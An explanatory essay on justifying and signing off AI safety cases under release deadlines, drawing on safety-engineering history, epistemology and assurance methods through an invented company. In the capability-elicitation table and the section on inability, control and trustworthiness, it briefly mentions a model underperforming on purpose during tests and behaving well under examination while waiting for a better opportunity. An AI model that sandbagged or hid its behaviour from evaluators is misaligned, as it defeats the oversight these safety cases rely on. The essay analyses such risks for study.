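# Justifying AI safety claims and signing them off under commercial deadlines

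## Safety cases, sign-off and release deadlines

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in Britain have written safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s and for oil platforms since the 1990s. In 2024, researchers began to adapt the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company can use a safety case to explain why it expects the release of such a model to cause no unacceptable harm. Someone other than the author then checks the argument, and a person with authority approves the release or holds it back.

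The launch date may already be set when this work is under way, and it can affect how much testing anyone does and how long the reviewers get. Three questions are easily confused: whether the system is safe, whether anyone is justified in believing that it is, and whether the company acted reasonably in releasing it. The answers can differ, because a company may release a harmless model on worthless evidence, or take care, gather good evidence and still release a model that later does harm.

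### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective states what would count as safe enough, which can be a number, such as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people, or a phrase, such as "no unacceptable risk". The scope specifies who can use the system, through what channel, with which safeguards and for how long. The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and records, and the arguments explain why that evidence is enough.

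The argument in a safety case is usually written as a tree. The top-level claim is that the system meets the objective. Below it are sub-claims that together imply it, and the author keeps dividing these until each is narrow enough for a test result or a document to support it directly.

A safety case needs an argument for an outcome, so good test results alone are not enough, and "we ran the best tests available" cannot be the top-level claim. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

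Larkfield, an invented company, has a modest model that writes and explains computer code. It wants to sell access through online accounts for twelve months and keep the model on its own servers. Its top-level claim is that the model, released in this way, poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is too weak to be of real help in a serious attack. Larkfield's argument is a cut-down version, with made-up numbers, of the full one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

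Larkfield first divides cyberattacks into familiar and new kinds. For the familiar kinds, it lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests the easiest, in which a person with some technical skill but no security training tries to find and exploit flaws in a power company's software. The reasoning is that a model too weak for the easiest case will be too weak for the harder ones. This is plausible but not certain, because a model might be useless to a beginner and still save an expert a month of work. Goemans and colleagues themselves ask for further work on AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent.

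Larkfield cannot test the model on a real power company, so it uses forty capture-the-flag exercises instead. These are puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string hidden in a vulnerable system. Beginners with a search engine solve six of the forty, beginners with the model solve nine, and apprentice security workers solve twenty. The model working alone with software tools, as an attacker might set it up, solves seven. Larkfield concludes that the model does not raise beginners to the level of apprentices.

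The whole argument now depends on inferring from forty exercises to the real world. That inference needs its own sub-claims, and each is open to a defeater, a fact or doubt that, if it holds, weakens or removes the support for a claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The exercises are a fair stand-in for real attacks | Outside security experts reviewed the set | The testers picked tasks that the model does badly |
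| Beginners with the model stay below apprentice level | Nine exercises solved, against twenty | Volunteers in a study try less hard than real attackers |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of repeated rounds of prompting, added tools and extra training | Somebody else has a better method, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| New kinds of attack will not make the risk unacceptable | A monitoring plan and an emergency shutdown procedure | Harm spreads faster than the response, or the company balks at withdrawing a product that earns money |

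The last row is the weakest. A monitoring plan is evidence that Larkfield intends to watch for new attacks, but hardly evidence that the model cannot assist one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written from the older field of safety engineering, faults the template at this point for attaching evidence to a broad claim with no argument in between.

Larkfield will also find it hard to define "safe enough". Goemans and colleagues state the threshold in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 per cent over the release period as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Over a twelve-month release, that is ten thousand times Buhl and colleagues' example of one in ten million, for disasters of roughly similar size. Nobody can tell from nine solved exercises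 out of forty whether Larkfield has met either threshold.

### Where the method came from

Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces the safety case in British nuclear regulation to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. A nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after a disaster. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations followed in 1992. According to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations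 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), nobody could lawfully operate an installation on the British continental shelf after 30 November 1995 unless HSE, the safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

Unlike a product launch date, that deadline put pressure on the operator to finish the work properly, because a platform without an accepted safety case had to stop operating. HSE estimated that compliance cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion to the end of 1995. It also saw evidence of a substantial fall in risk, although it was partly judging its own rules. Only nine of the 21 companies in a survey acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety.

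Researchers began applying safety cases to AI in 2024, first Clymer and colleagues in March and then Buhl, Goemans and their colleagues. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the practice. Aircraft engineers start a safety case during design and maintain it until the aircraft is retired, whereas AI researchers have mostly pictured a document that a company writes about a finished model before release. Buhl and colleagues do briefly recommend the longer practice. The timing matters for deadlines because a company that starts its safety case after finishing the model has only the time left before launch to find out that the case fails.

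### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Larkfield argued that the AI was too weak to do harm, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. They distinguish it from the alternatives by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). They add a fourth argument, deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system, much as the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety. They expect developers to need deference only when AI has become too complex for people to assess unaided.

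Inability is the easiest of these to support, because testers can try hard to elicit the dangerous behaviour and report that they failed. It is also the first argument that developers lose as models become more capable. A model that can do much of a skilled programmer's work can probably help an attacker too, so its developer must then argue that restrictions, such as monitoring its output, work even when users and models try to get round them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the model could do serious harm but argues that it will not. Tests provide weak evidence for this, since a model might behave well under examination and wait for a better opportunity.

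Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for supporting any safety argument beyond inability, the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. Safety therefore tends to become harder to justify as a model becomes more capable and more valuable to its owner.

### Author, reviewer, decision-maker

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, perhaps the board of directors or a regulator, then decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The developer writes the case because it knows the system best and creates the risk. The British government took the same position in Parliament after the Piper Alpha disaster, saying that the operator has the primary responsibility for safety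 (Hansard, 1990).

The obvious drawback of a safety case is that its author wants the system to be approved. Wilkinson's remedy is a competent, independent regulator with the legal power to forbid the activity. Clymer and colleagues would add a "risk case", in which outside experts set out how the system could do harm, so that the decision-maker also hears the argument against approval. Feakins and colleagues are unconvinced, and point out that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

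Sign-off is the recorded decision by which a person or body with authority accepts a safety claim and lets the work proceed. Companies differ in who holds that authority, but the signature means much the same everywhere. Whoever signs for Larkfield asserts that the evidence supports the claim in the stated setting and accepts the doubts that the safety case leaves unresolved. Safety engineers speak of a "risk owner", who must decide whether to accept the remaining doubt or spend more on reducing it.

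Larkfield's sales staff and customers will never read the safety case, so the approval is most of the evidence they have. That approval is only as reliable as the signatories' reading of the case, which can be cursory. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that officials signed off the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

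### What sets the date

If a rival announces a competing model for next week, Larkfield has no duty to match it, but every week of waiting may lose it customers, and nobody at the company knows how many. Larkfield can move a date it has announced itself if its leaders will accept the consequences, mostly embarrassment. A customer contract is less flexible, since it may name a delivery date and a penalty. Fundraising can also create a deadline, because investors may want to see the product released before they pay. If cash is short, a delay can threaten the jobs of the people who write and review the safety case.

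Commercial pressure can bias a safety case without anyone lying. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the argument in their safety case template could fail if evaluators choose tasks on which the model performs poorly, perhaps because of pressure to release. A tester who has time for only forty of two hundred possible exercises has to choose among them, and may favour those the model is likely to fail without feeling dishonest.

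Deadlines can also weaken a safety case by limiting the effort that goes into testing. Under the strictest standard in the template, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further rounds bring little gain, and nobody can predict when that will happen. A fixed date ends this work regardless of how much testers are still gaining. For an inability argument, the resulting error can only make the model look safer than it is, because less effort makes it look less capable.

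### Belief, justification and knowledge

The director who signs for Larkfield is justified in believing the model safe if she has good enough grounds, whether or not the belief turns out to be true. If the testers chose the exercises well and tried hard, she may be justified and still be wrong, because an attacker already has a tool that makes the model far more capable than anyone at Larkfield had reason to expect. If she signs without opening the file because the launch is on Thursday, and the model happens to be harmless, her belief is true but unjustified.

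On a simple definition, knowledge is justified true belief. The director knows that the model is safe if she believes it is, the belief is true, and she has good enough grounds for it. Philosophers have found problems with this definition, but it is adequate for distinguishing these two cases. She does not know that the model is safe in either case. When the unexpected tool is present, the model isn't safe, and on the Thursday she has no grounds for believing that it is.

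A defeater can take away the director's justification for believing the model is safe, even if the model hasn't changed. If the director learns, after reading the file carefully, that the testers dropped thirty exercises the model had solved, the model may still be safe. But the score of nine out of forty no longer supports that conclusion as it seemed to, and she can't go on believing it as before. Buhl and colleagues concede that authors can rarely prove a safety claim with certainty and that defeaters may override the reasons for it, so she can hardly wait until every conceivable doubt is gone. She does need to know which doubts somebody investigated and whether they had enough time to do so.

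A launch date is not by itself a defeater. If Larkfield finished its testing with a month to spare, the date did not weaken its safety case. The date is a concern if the company chose its tests to fit it, or would have released the model whatever the tests found. Someone who sees only the file and the signature may not be able to tell these situations apart. It also remains open whether anyone knows that the system is safe if the company fixed the date before the evidence was in.

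## What philosophers say it takes to be justified in believing a system safe

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very well built and has often needed repairs. People have hinted that she may not be seaworthy, and the owner suspects that he ought to have her overhauled, which would cost him a good deal. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that she has come through many storms, that Providence will surely look after so many families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

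Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no excuse, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes instead that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many others safely. He thinks the owner is still exactly as guilty and has merely escaped discovery, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief, not on whether the ship arrives safely.

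Clifford thinks the owner had a duty to inspect the ship however sure he felt that she was sound. One might object that the owner did wrong only in sending her out uninspected, and that his private beliefs were his own business. But Clifford also thinks that someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. Researchers have since tested psychological claims of this kind in experiments on self-serving judgement. If Clifford is right, it matters whether a company's testers start work before or after management has told everyone that the model is safe.

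Clifford imagines a busy man who says he has no time for the long study he would need to judge certain questions, and replies that the man should then have no time to believe. But Clifford also says that people often have a duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, because acting is how they get better evidence. On this view, Larkfield's director could release the coding model to a few hundred customers to learn how they use it, provided she neither believed nor told them that it was safe. This permission is easy to abuse, since the people at risk from such an experiment may never have agreed to it.

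The director did not run the tests, so she also has to rely on what others tell her. Clifford allows this when she has reasonable grounds for thinking that they know the subject and are telling the truth as far as they know it. He contrasts this with historical documents whose writers left out the events that did not suit them and played up the ones that did, from which a historian can get only conjecture. A team that hopes to launch may have written its test report in the same way, so the director needs some reason to think it didn't.

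### James and the forced choice

Clifford's general rule is that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Bivona writes in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876* that Clifford's essay drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold and others, and that twenty years later it helped provoke a reply from the American philosopher William James.

In *The Will to Believe*, James separates two aims: believing what is true and avoiding what is false. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James thinks the balance between these aims is partly a matter of temperament, and he compares Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

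James allows feeling to settle a question only if evidence cannot settle it and the choice is a "genuine option", meaning one that is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both sides seem believable to the person who faces it, and forced if she cannot avoid choosing. It is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and she can't reverse the decision.

James's permission to believe covers only questions that evidence by its nature can't decide, and a few more weeks of testing could do a lot to settle whether a model is dangerous. A director whose rival is about to launch could still quote James in support of believing her model safe, on the grounds that her choice is forced. According to Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a commentary on the essay, any choice between doing something now and not doing it now is forced, since putting it off is choosing not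 to do it now. But the launch date forces her only to release on Thursday or not, and she can do either while suspending judgement about the model.

James says that we record physical facts rather than make them, and that we seldom need to decide about them so quickly that we must risk believing a premature theory. Courts, by contrast, have to decide on the best evidence available at the moment. Sign-off is more like a trial, because somebody has to rule by a certain day. Still, a judge partly makes the law she declares, whereas the director does not make the model safe by declaring it so. In some of James's other examples, belief can help to make itself true. Train passengers, for instance, would overpower a few robbers if each trusted the rest to stand up too. Larkfield's confidence may help it to raise money, but it has no effect on what an attacker can do with the model.

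James's remarks about investigators are more useful to a company. He thinks that someone with no interest in the result makes a hopeless investigator, and that the best one is eager for a particular answer but equally nervous of being deceived. By that standard, Larkfield's testers can want the launch and still do good work, as long as the approaching date doesn't make them less nervous of being deceived.

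### A right answer by luck

The owner of Clifford's sound ship had a true belief but no good reason for it. A person can also have good reasons for a true belief and still be right only by luck. Gettier (1963) used such cases in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* to argue against defining knowledge as justified true belief.

In one Gettier problem, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it. Almost all epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge, agree with this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's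 *Gettier Problems*.

Gettier assumes that a person who deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too, even if the original belief is false. Someone could avoid Gettier's problem by insisting that only certainty justifies belief, but safety claims are rarely certain.

A rushed test can produce the same structure. Suppose Larkfield planned to run its exercises twice, a week apart, but has time for only one run before the launch date. The equipment passes its checks in the morning, but that night a software update cuts the model off from its tools. The logs look normal, so the testers report that the model, working alone with its tools, solved seven of the forty exercises. The director reads the report and infers that the model falls well short of the apprentice security workers, who solved twenty. She is right, because with working tools the model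 would have solved eight. But she based her conclusion on a false report, and the same fault could have given a much stronger model the same low score.

She is justified, since she had good reason to trust the run. The deadline left no time for the second run, which would probably have exposed the fault. This release does no harm. The danger is that Larkfield will put its next, stronger model through the same broken equipment.

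### Three accounts of one hurried approval

Philosophers disagree about what justification requires and what more knowledge requires. Their disagreement matters most when a deadline has influenced which evidence a company collected, and that evidence supports the claim that the system is safe.

Suppose that Larkfield's tools work, but its testers had time for only forty of the two hundred exercises, and most of those forty are of a kind that the model does badly. The testers chose them in good faith, and outside experts confirm that each one is realistic. Beginners with the model again solve nine and apprentices twenty. On the full two hundred, the beginners would have come much closer to the apprentices but still scored below them. The file does not record how the testers chose the exercises. The director reads it carefully, reaches the true conclusion that the model does not raise beginners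 to apprentice level, and signs.

In *Evidentialism*, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee (1985) hold that a person's belief is justified at a given time if it fits the evidence she has then. The director's belief fits the file, so on a straightforward reading it is justified. How the testers chose matters only if she has evidence about it.

This seems to reward managers who don't ask questions. An evidentialist can reply that the director may have managed the inquiry badly, which is a fault in her conduct, but still believe what her evidence supports. She also has more evidence than the file contains. She knows there was a launch date, and an experienced director knows that people in a hurry may choose samples badly. If she takes that into account, nine against twenty supports her conclusion less strongly, though she can't tell how much less without asking the testers.

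Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning are usually reliable, unlike wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. Reliability comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away. Likewise, a belief based on a random or varied sample is more justified than one based on a biased or narrow sample.

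Goldman requires that reasoning usually lead to true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs, and that those starting beliefs be justified themselves. The director's last step, from the file to the conclusion, is sound. The problem is her earlier assumption that the forty exercises were a fair sample. Goldman recognises a sense in which such a person is justified, because she did as well as could be expected in her position. He calls this "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" and thinks it is too weak for knowledge, which requires the earlier steps to be sound as well.

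Goldman's account may not support this verdict on the director, because it counts only processes inside the believer's own head, and the biased selection happened in the testers' heads. Goldman adopts this restriction "with some hesitation". It would be natural to extend his account to a company's whole approval procedure, but he did not do so himself.

He also admits that he can't say exactly how broadly to describe a process. The process behind the director's belief could be described as reading a test report, as reading a test report three days before a launch, or as Larkfield's approval of this particular model. The last happens only once, so on a simple count of successes it is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* draws a related distinction between reliability in scenarios close to the one in question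 and a method's reliability across all or many of its uses.

Goldman leaves open whether a process's reliability depends only on its actual long-run record or also on the results it would give in other realistic circumstances. The difference matters in practice for safety. A director who approves every model might so far have approved ten, all harmless. Her record would be perfect, as was the shipowner's before his ship sank. Only the second reading captures her fault, which is that she would have approved a dangerous model too. A company could check for this by slipping a deliberately flawed safety case in among the real ones and seeing whether she rejects it.

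Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson's *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief* (1969) is mainly an account of knowledge. On this account, a belief that rests on other beliefs is knowledge only if it is true, the person is completely justified in holding it, and nothing defeats the justification. The defeater may be a fact she has never heard of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes conditions within a person's perspective from those outside it, which can stop her justified true belief from being knowledge. The biased choice of exercises is outside the director's perspective, so her belief can be justified without being knowledge.

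Lehrer and Paxson could not count every fact that would cast doubt on a belief as a defeater. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (Hauptli, 2013) goes through their main example. A professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother, a pathological liar, has said that his twin brother did it. If the professor heard what she said but not that she lies, he would have reason to doubt what he saw. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that he doesn't know Tom stole the book because of a lie he never heard.

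Their solution is that a fact defeats a person's justification only if she is completely justified in believing the fact false, and adding it to her evidence would leave her belief no longer completely justified. A further condition stops a harmless fact from becoming a defeater when it is joined in one statement with an unrelated fact she is mistaken about. The professor had no view about what Tom's mother said, so the mother's lie is not a defeater. The director had good reason to think the forty exercises were typical of the two hundred. The fact that they were not typical is a defeater, provided that her justification was complete to begin with.

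Hauptli passes on an objection to the word "completely" from another philosopher, Ralph Baergen. People rarely or never have the highest possible degree of justification, and if "completely" means something less, somebody has to say how much less. Assurance engineers face the same problem with their standard of indefeasibility, which requires that no credible doubt remain that would change the conclusion. Misleading defeaters also cause them trouble. If the director hears on Wednesday that an outsider has used the model to break into a power company, the story may be as false as Mrs Grabit's, but she would have to investigate to find out, and that may take longer than a day.

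The three accounts agree about many approvals. The table assumes throughout that Larkfield's conclusion is true.

| What happened | Evidentialism (Feldman and Conee) | Reliable process (Goldman) | Undefeated justification (Lehrer and Paxson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small but fair sample, file read carefully | Justified, as far as forty exercises go | Justified, as far as forty exercises go | Can know, if the justification is complete and nothing defeats it |
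| Biased sample, director can't tell | Justified by the file | Justified only in the weaker sense | May be justified, but does not know |
| Biased sample, director ignores a warning about it | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified, so does not know |
| File signed unread because the launch is due | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified, so does not know |

In Goldman's example of an ignored warning, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that his memories of being seven are false. They are lying and the memories are genuine, but Jones is no longer justified in relying on them, because he ignores strong evidence he already has. Goldman does not extend this to evidence a person never collected. He thinks a belief can sometimes be justified even if further investigation would have changed it.

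So neither Goldman nor an evidentialist has to object to a deadline just because it shortened the testing. A small, fair sample gives weaker support, and the director can lower her confidence to match, but she can't adjust for a biased sample that looks fair. Of the three accounts, Goldman's seems the most useful to customers and the public. They can't weigh evidence they have never read, but they can ask how Larkfield chooses its tests and whether it has ever refused to approve a model.

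### When more is at stake

Nine exercises against twenty might be enough to justify believing that a model won't help a teenager win a puzzle contest, but it seems too little to justify believing that the model won't help someone black out a city. Some philosophers accept this difference as real and hold that the evidence a person needs depends on what happens if she is wrong.

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath (2002) describe a traveller who hears from a stranger that a train stops at a small town. The stranger's word is good enough if little depends on it, but the traveller ought to check if his career depends on reaching the town in time. Fantl and McGrath conclude that a person is justified in believing something only if it would be rational for her to act as if it were true. Jason Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, argues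 similarly that the stakes can affect whether a person knows something, even if she is unaware of them.

Their opponents, the purists, hold that only things that bear on the truth of a belief can affect whether someone knows it. They find it strange that two people could read the same file with the same care and one could know less because she has more to lose, or that someone could lose knowledge by accepting a large bet. They explain the train case by saying that the traveller knows as much as before but now needs more than that to act on it.

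On Fantl and McGrath's principle, the director is justified in believing the model safe only if she could rationally act as if it were. High stakes can make this condition harder to meet, and an expensive delay can make it easier, because release is rational in more cases when waiting costs more. But they offer this only as a necessary condition. Meeting it gives her no evidence that the model is safe, and if her file contains no good evidence, she isn't justified however much a delay would cost.

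It also matters whose losses count. Stanley, and Fantl and McGrath, are concerned mainly with the stakes for the believer. Applied to a company, their view has the unattractive result that the firm could make its belief easier to justify by arranging for others to bear the harm. In Clifford's example, only the shipowner was insured, not the emigrants on his ship. Clifford condemned the shipowner's belief partly because it was of great importance to other people, and a defender of the stakes view could similarly count the losses that the believer ought to care about. A purist avoids the problem by weighing everyone's losses when deciding what to do, not when judging whether the belief is justified.

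### Who accepts the claim

Scientists face a version of the same problem when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that this decision requires a value judgment. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would ask for much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

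If Rudner is right, Larkfield's testers make a value judgement whenever they write that the model "does not" help beginners, because they have decided how much risk of error to tolerate. They may not notice this decision, and a launch date could influence it without changing any test result.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake may do far more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. A school that wants the model for programming lessons and a power company that fears attackers could use the same probability and decide differently.

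Rudner had already considered this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Testers also make choices before they have anything to report, such as which exercises to run and when to stop. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore can't remove every value judgement from the testing, but it moves the largest one, whether to release, to someone with the authority to make it.

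It is also hard to do, since Larkfield's testers may have no trustworthy figure to give. They could still report a range, with reasons, and leave the word "safe" out of their report. Whoever signs then has to accept or refuse the claim that the system is safe.

### Releasing without believing

A simple calculation separates the director's belief from her decision. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model now causes serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *D* the loss from delay. Suppose for now that waiting removes all the danger. The average loss is then *p* × *L* from releasing and *D* from waiting, so releasing is better when *p* × *L* is less than *D*.

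Suppose the evidence supports a 2 per cent chance of harm and a delay would cost $50 million. The harm would cost society as a whole $10 billion, of which Larkfield would bear $1 billion. Larkfield's expected loss from releasing is $20 million, less than the cost of the delay, so it releases. Society's expected loss is $200 million, so it would rather wait. With these losses, Larkfield prefers to release whenever the chance of harm, *p*, is below 5 per cent, and society only when *p* is below 0.5 per cent. Between those figures they disagree even if they accept the same evidence.

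Delay may also cost Larkfield and society different amounts. If customers go to a rival, the rival gains the sales Larkfield loses, so society may lose much less than $50 million. If the model would have saved many people a lot of work, society may lose more. If the delay cost society $300 million, society too would do better to release at 2 per cent.

Waiting seldom removes the danger completely, and it reduces the danger only through the work done in the meantime. If another month of testing and repair would cut the chance of harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, waiting would save society $100 million on average, or $50 million after subtracting the cost of the delay. If it would cut the chance only to 1.6 per cent, waiting would save $40 million on average, which is less than the delay costs, so society should release the system now.

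In all these examples, changing *D* can reverse the decision but does not change *p*. The director can reasonably release a model without believing it safe, if she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of harm and the delay would cost enough. She can also be justified in thinking a model very probably harmless and still be right to hold it back. Fantl and McGrath's condition links justified belief to action again. At 2 per cent, a director who counts only Larkfield's losses can rationally act as if the model were safe, and one who counts everybody's can't. A purist would say that the two directors are equally justified in their beliefs about the model and differ only over what to do with it.

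The word "unacceptable" in Larkfield's top-level claim can hide this difference. If the company lets the cost of delay affect what it finds acceptable, a rival's announcement can make an unacceptable risk acceptable, even though neither the model nor the evidence has changed. Such a change is easier to see if the company fixes the acceptable level of risk before testing starts.

The launch date can also affect the estimate of *p*. Suppose the testers, anxious not to delay the launch, choose optimistic assumptions and report 0.4 per cent when their evidence supports 2 per cent. Society's expected loss then appears to be $40 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so even a director who counts everybody's losses will release the system. Her arithmetic is correct, but she should have waited, given the evidence the testers had.

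## What assurance engineers require of a safety argument, and how much testing time it needs

Larkfield's director needs a way to check the argument behind her testers' estimate before she relies on it. Assurance engineers, who justify claims about critical systems such as aircraft software, have detailed rules for checking such arguments. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International wrote one of the stricter sets, Assurance 2.0. They use the term "assurance cases", which covers safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability.

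In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) concede that developers often see assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. They propose making it stricter but starting it earlier, so that engineers develop the assurance case alongside the system and use it to decide what to work on next.

### Valid steps and weighty evidence

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a teaching example by the engineer Michael Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The case for Tim is that he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, is known for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All of this could be true of a bad driver who got his licence last week.

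Assurance 2.0 asks for deductive steps, in which the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them, rather than inductive steps, in which they only make it more likely. To make Tim's case deductive, its author has to add a side claim that these topics cover everything that matters about Tim's driving, and find evidence for it. Writing the side claim down gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

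In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the cyber template that Larkfield adapted. They expanded the part about new kinds of attack into a claim that the developer can detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and removing the model at most one. The total is sure to stay within seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the last one ends, so the argument needs a side claim that there are no delays between stages. A reviewer who knows that the company's managers are hard to reach at weekends has reason to doubt that side claim.

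While a system is under development, Bloomfield and Rushby let the author fill such a hole with a side claim that reads "something missing here". No evidence supports this claim, so it marks the step as unfinished. If it is still there at launch, the argument is incomplete.

A valid argument can still rest on poor evidence. Suppose testers use a program to judge whether each test passed, and their evidence that it judges correctly is that it did well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that result is no evidence that the program can judge the new ones, because it would have done just as well on the previous version either way.

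Bloomfield and Rushby therefore weigh evidence by asking how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they recommend, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true. It runs from 1 for the strongest support, through 0 for evidence that makes no difference, to −1 for the strongest evidence against.

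Suppose Larkfield's model would get the low score recorded in the file 95 per cent of the time if it were weak. If the testers had months to draw out a model's ability, a capable one might score that low only 5 per cent of the time, and the measure would be 0.9. If they had only an afternoon, a capable model might get the same low score 60 per cent of the time, and the measure would fall to 0.23.

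These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby seldom recommend calculating real ones. They think rough judgements such as "low", "medium" and "high" already help, because to make them the author has to consider how the evidence would look if the claim were false. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method includes no rule for how much weight is enough, so two honest reviewers could still disagree about whether to accept Larkfield's score.

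### Doubts, and what to do with those that remain

The next task is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some show that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the testers ran too few tests. Others are evidence that the claim is false. In the seven-day argument, the company has successfully rehearsed its emergency shutdown, but there is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. Until somebody resolves that doubt, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree, count as unsupported.

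The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes or wants. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could build a countercase, a full argument that the system does not meet its top-level claim. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. It resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby did not yet know how useful countercases would be in practice.

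Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case's authors attack it first, then colleagues who did not work on it, and finally outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets that of the defence. They also report that outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch a missile inadvertently. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

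A search for defeaters is hard to fit into a launch schedule because nobody knows in advance how many it will find. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for authors includes the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long work will take. In their example, a team consults safety engineers at another company and then doubles its time estimate for a single task.

They also suggest prioritising defeaters that are likely to hold, would do the most damage to the case and take little effort to check. This order is sensible for a team that will get through the whole list. But if the launch date interrupts the work, the defeaters left unchecked will tend to be those that take the most effort to check, and these can easily be serious.

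Some doubts remain however thorough the search. A system may be able to tolerate two faults, and its engineers may have good reason to expect no more, but a third could still occur. Under Assurance 2.0, such a residual doubt is acceptable if somebody assesses the risk, consciously accepts it and records the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add that small doubts can accumulate, so a hundred unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be unacceptable even if ten would be acceptable.

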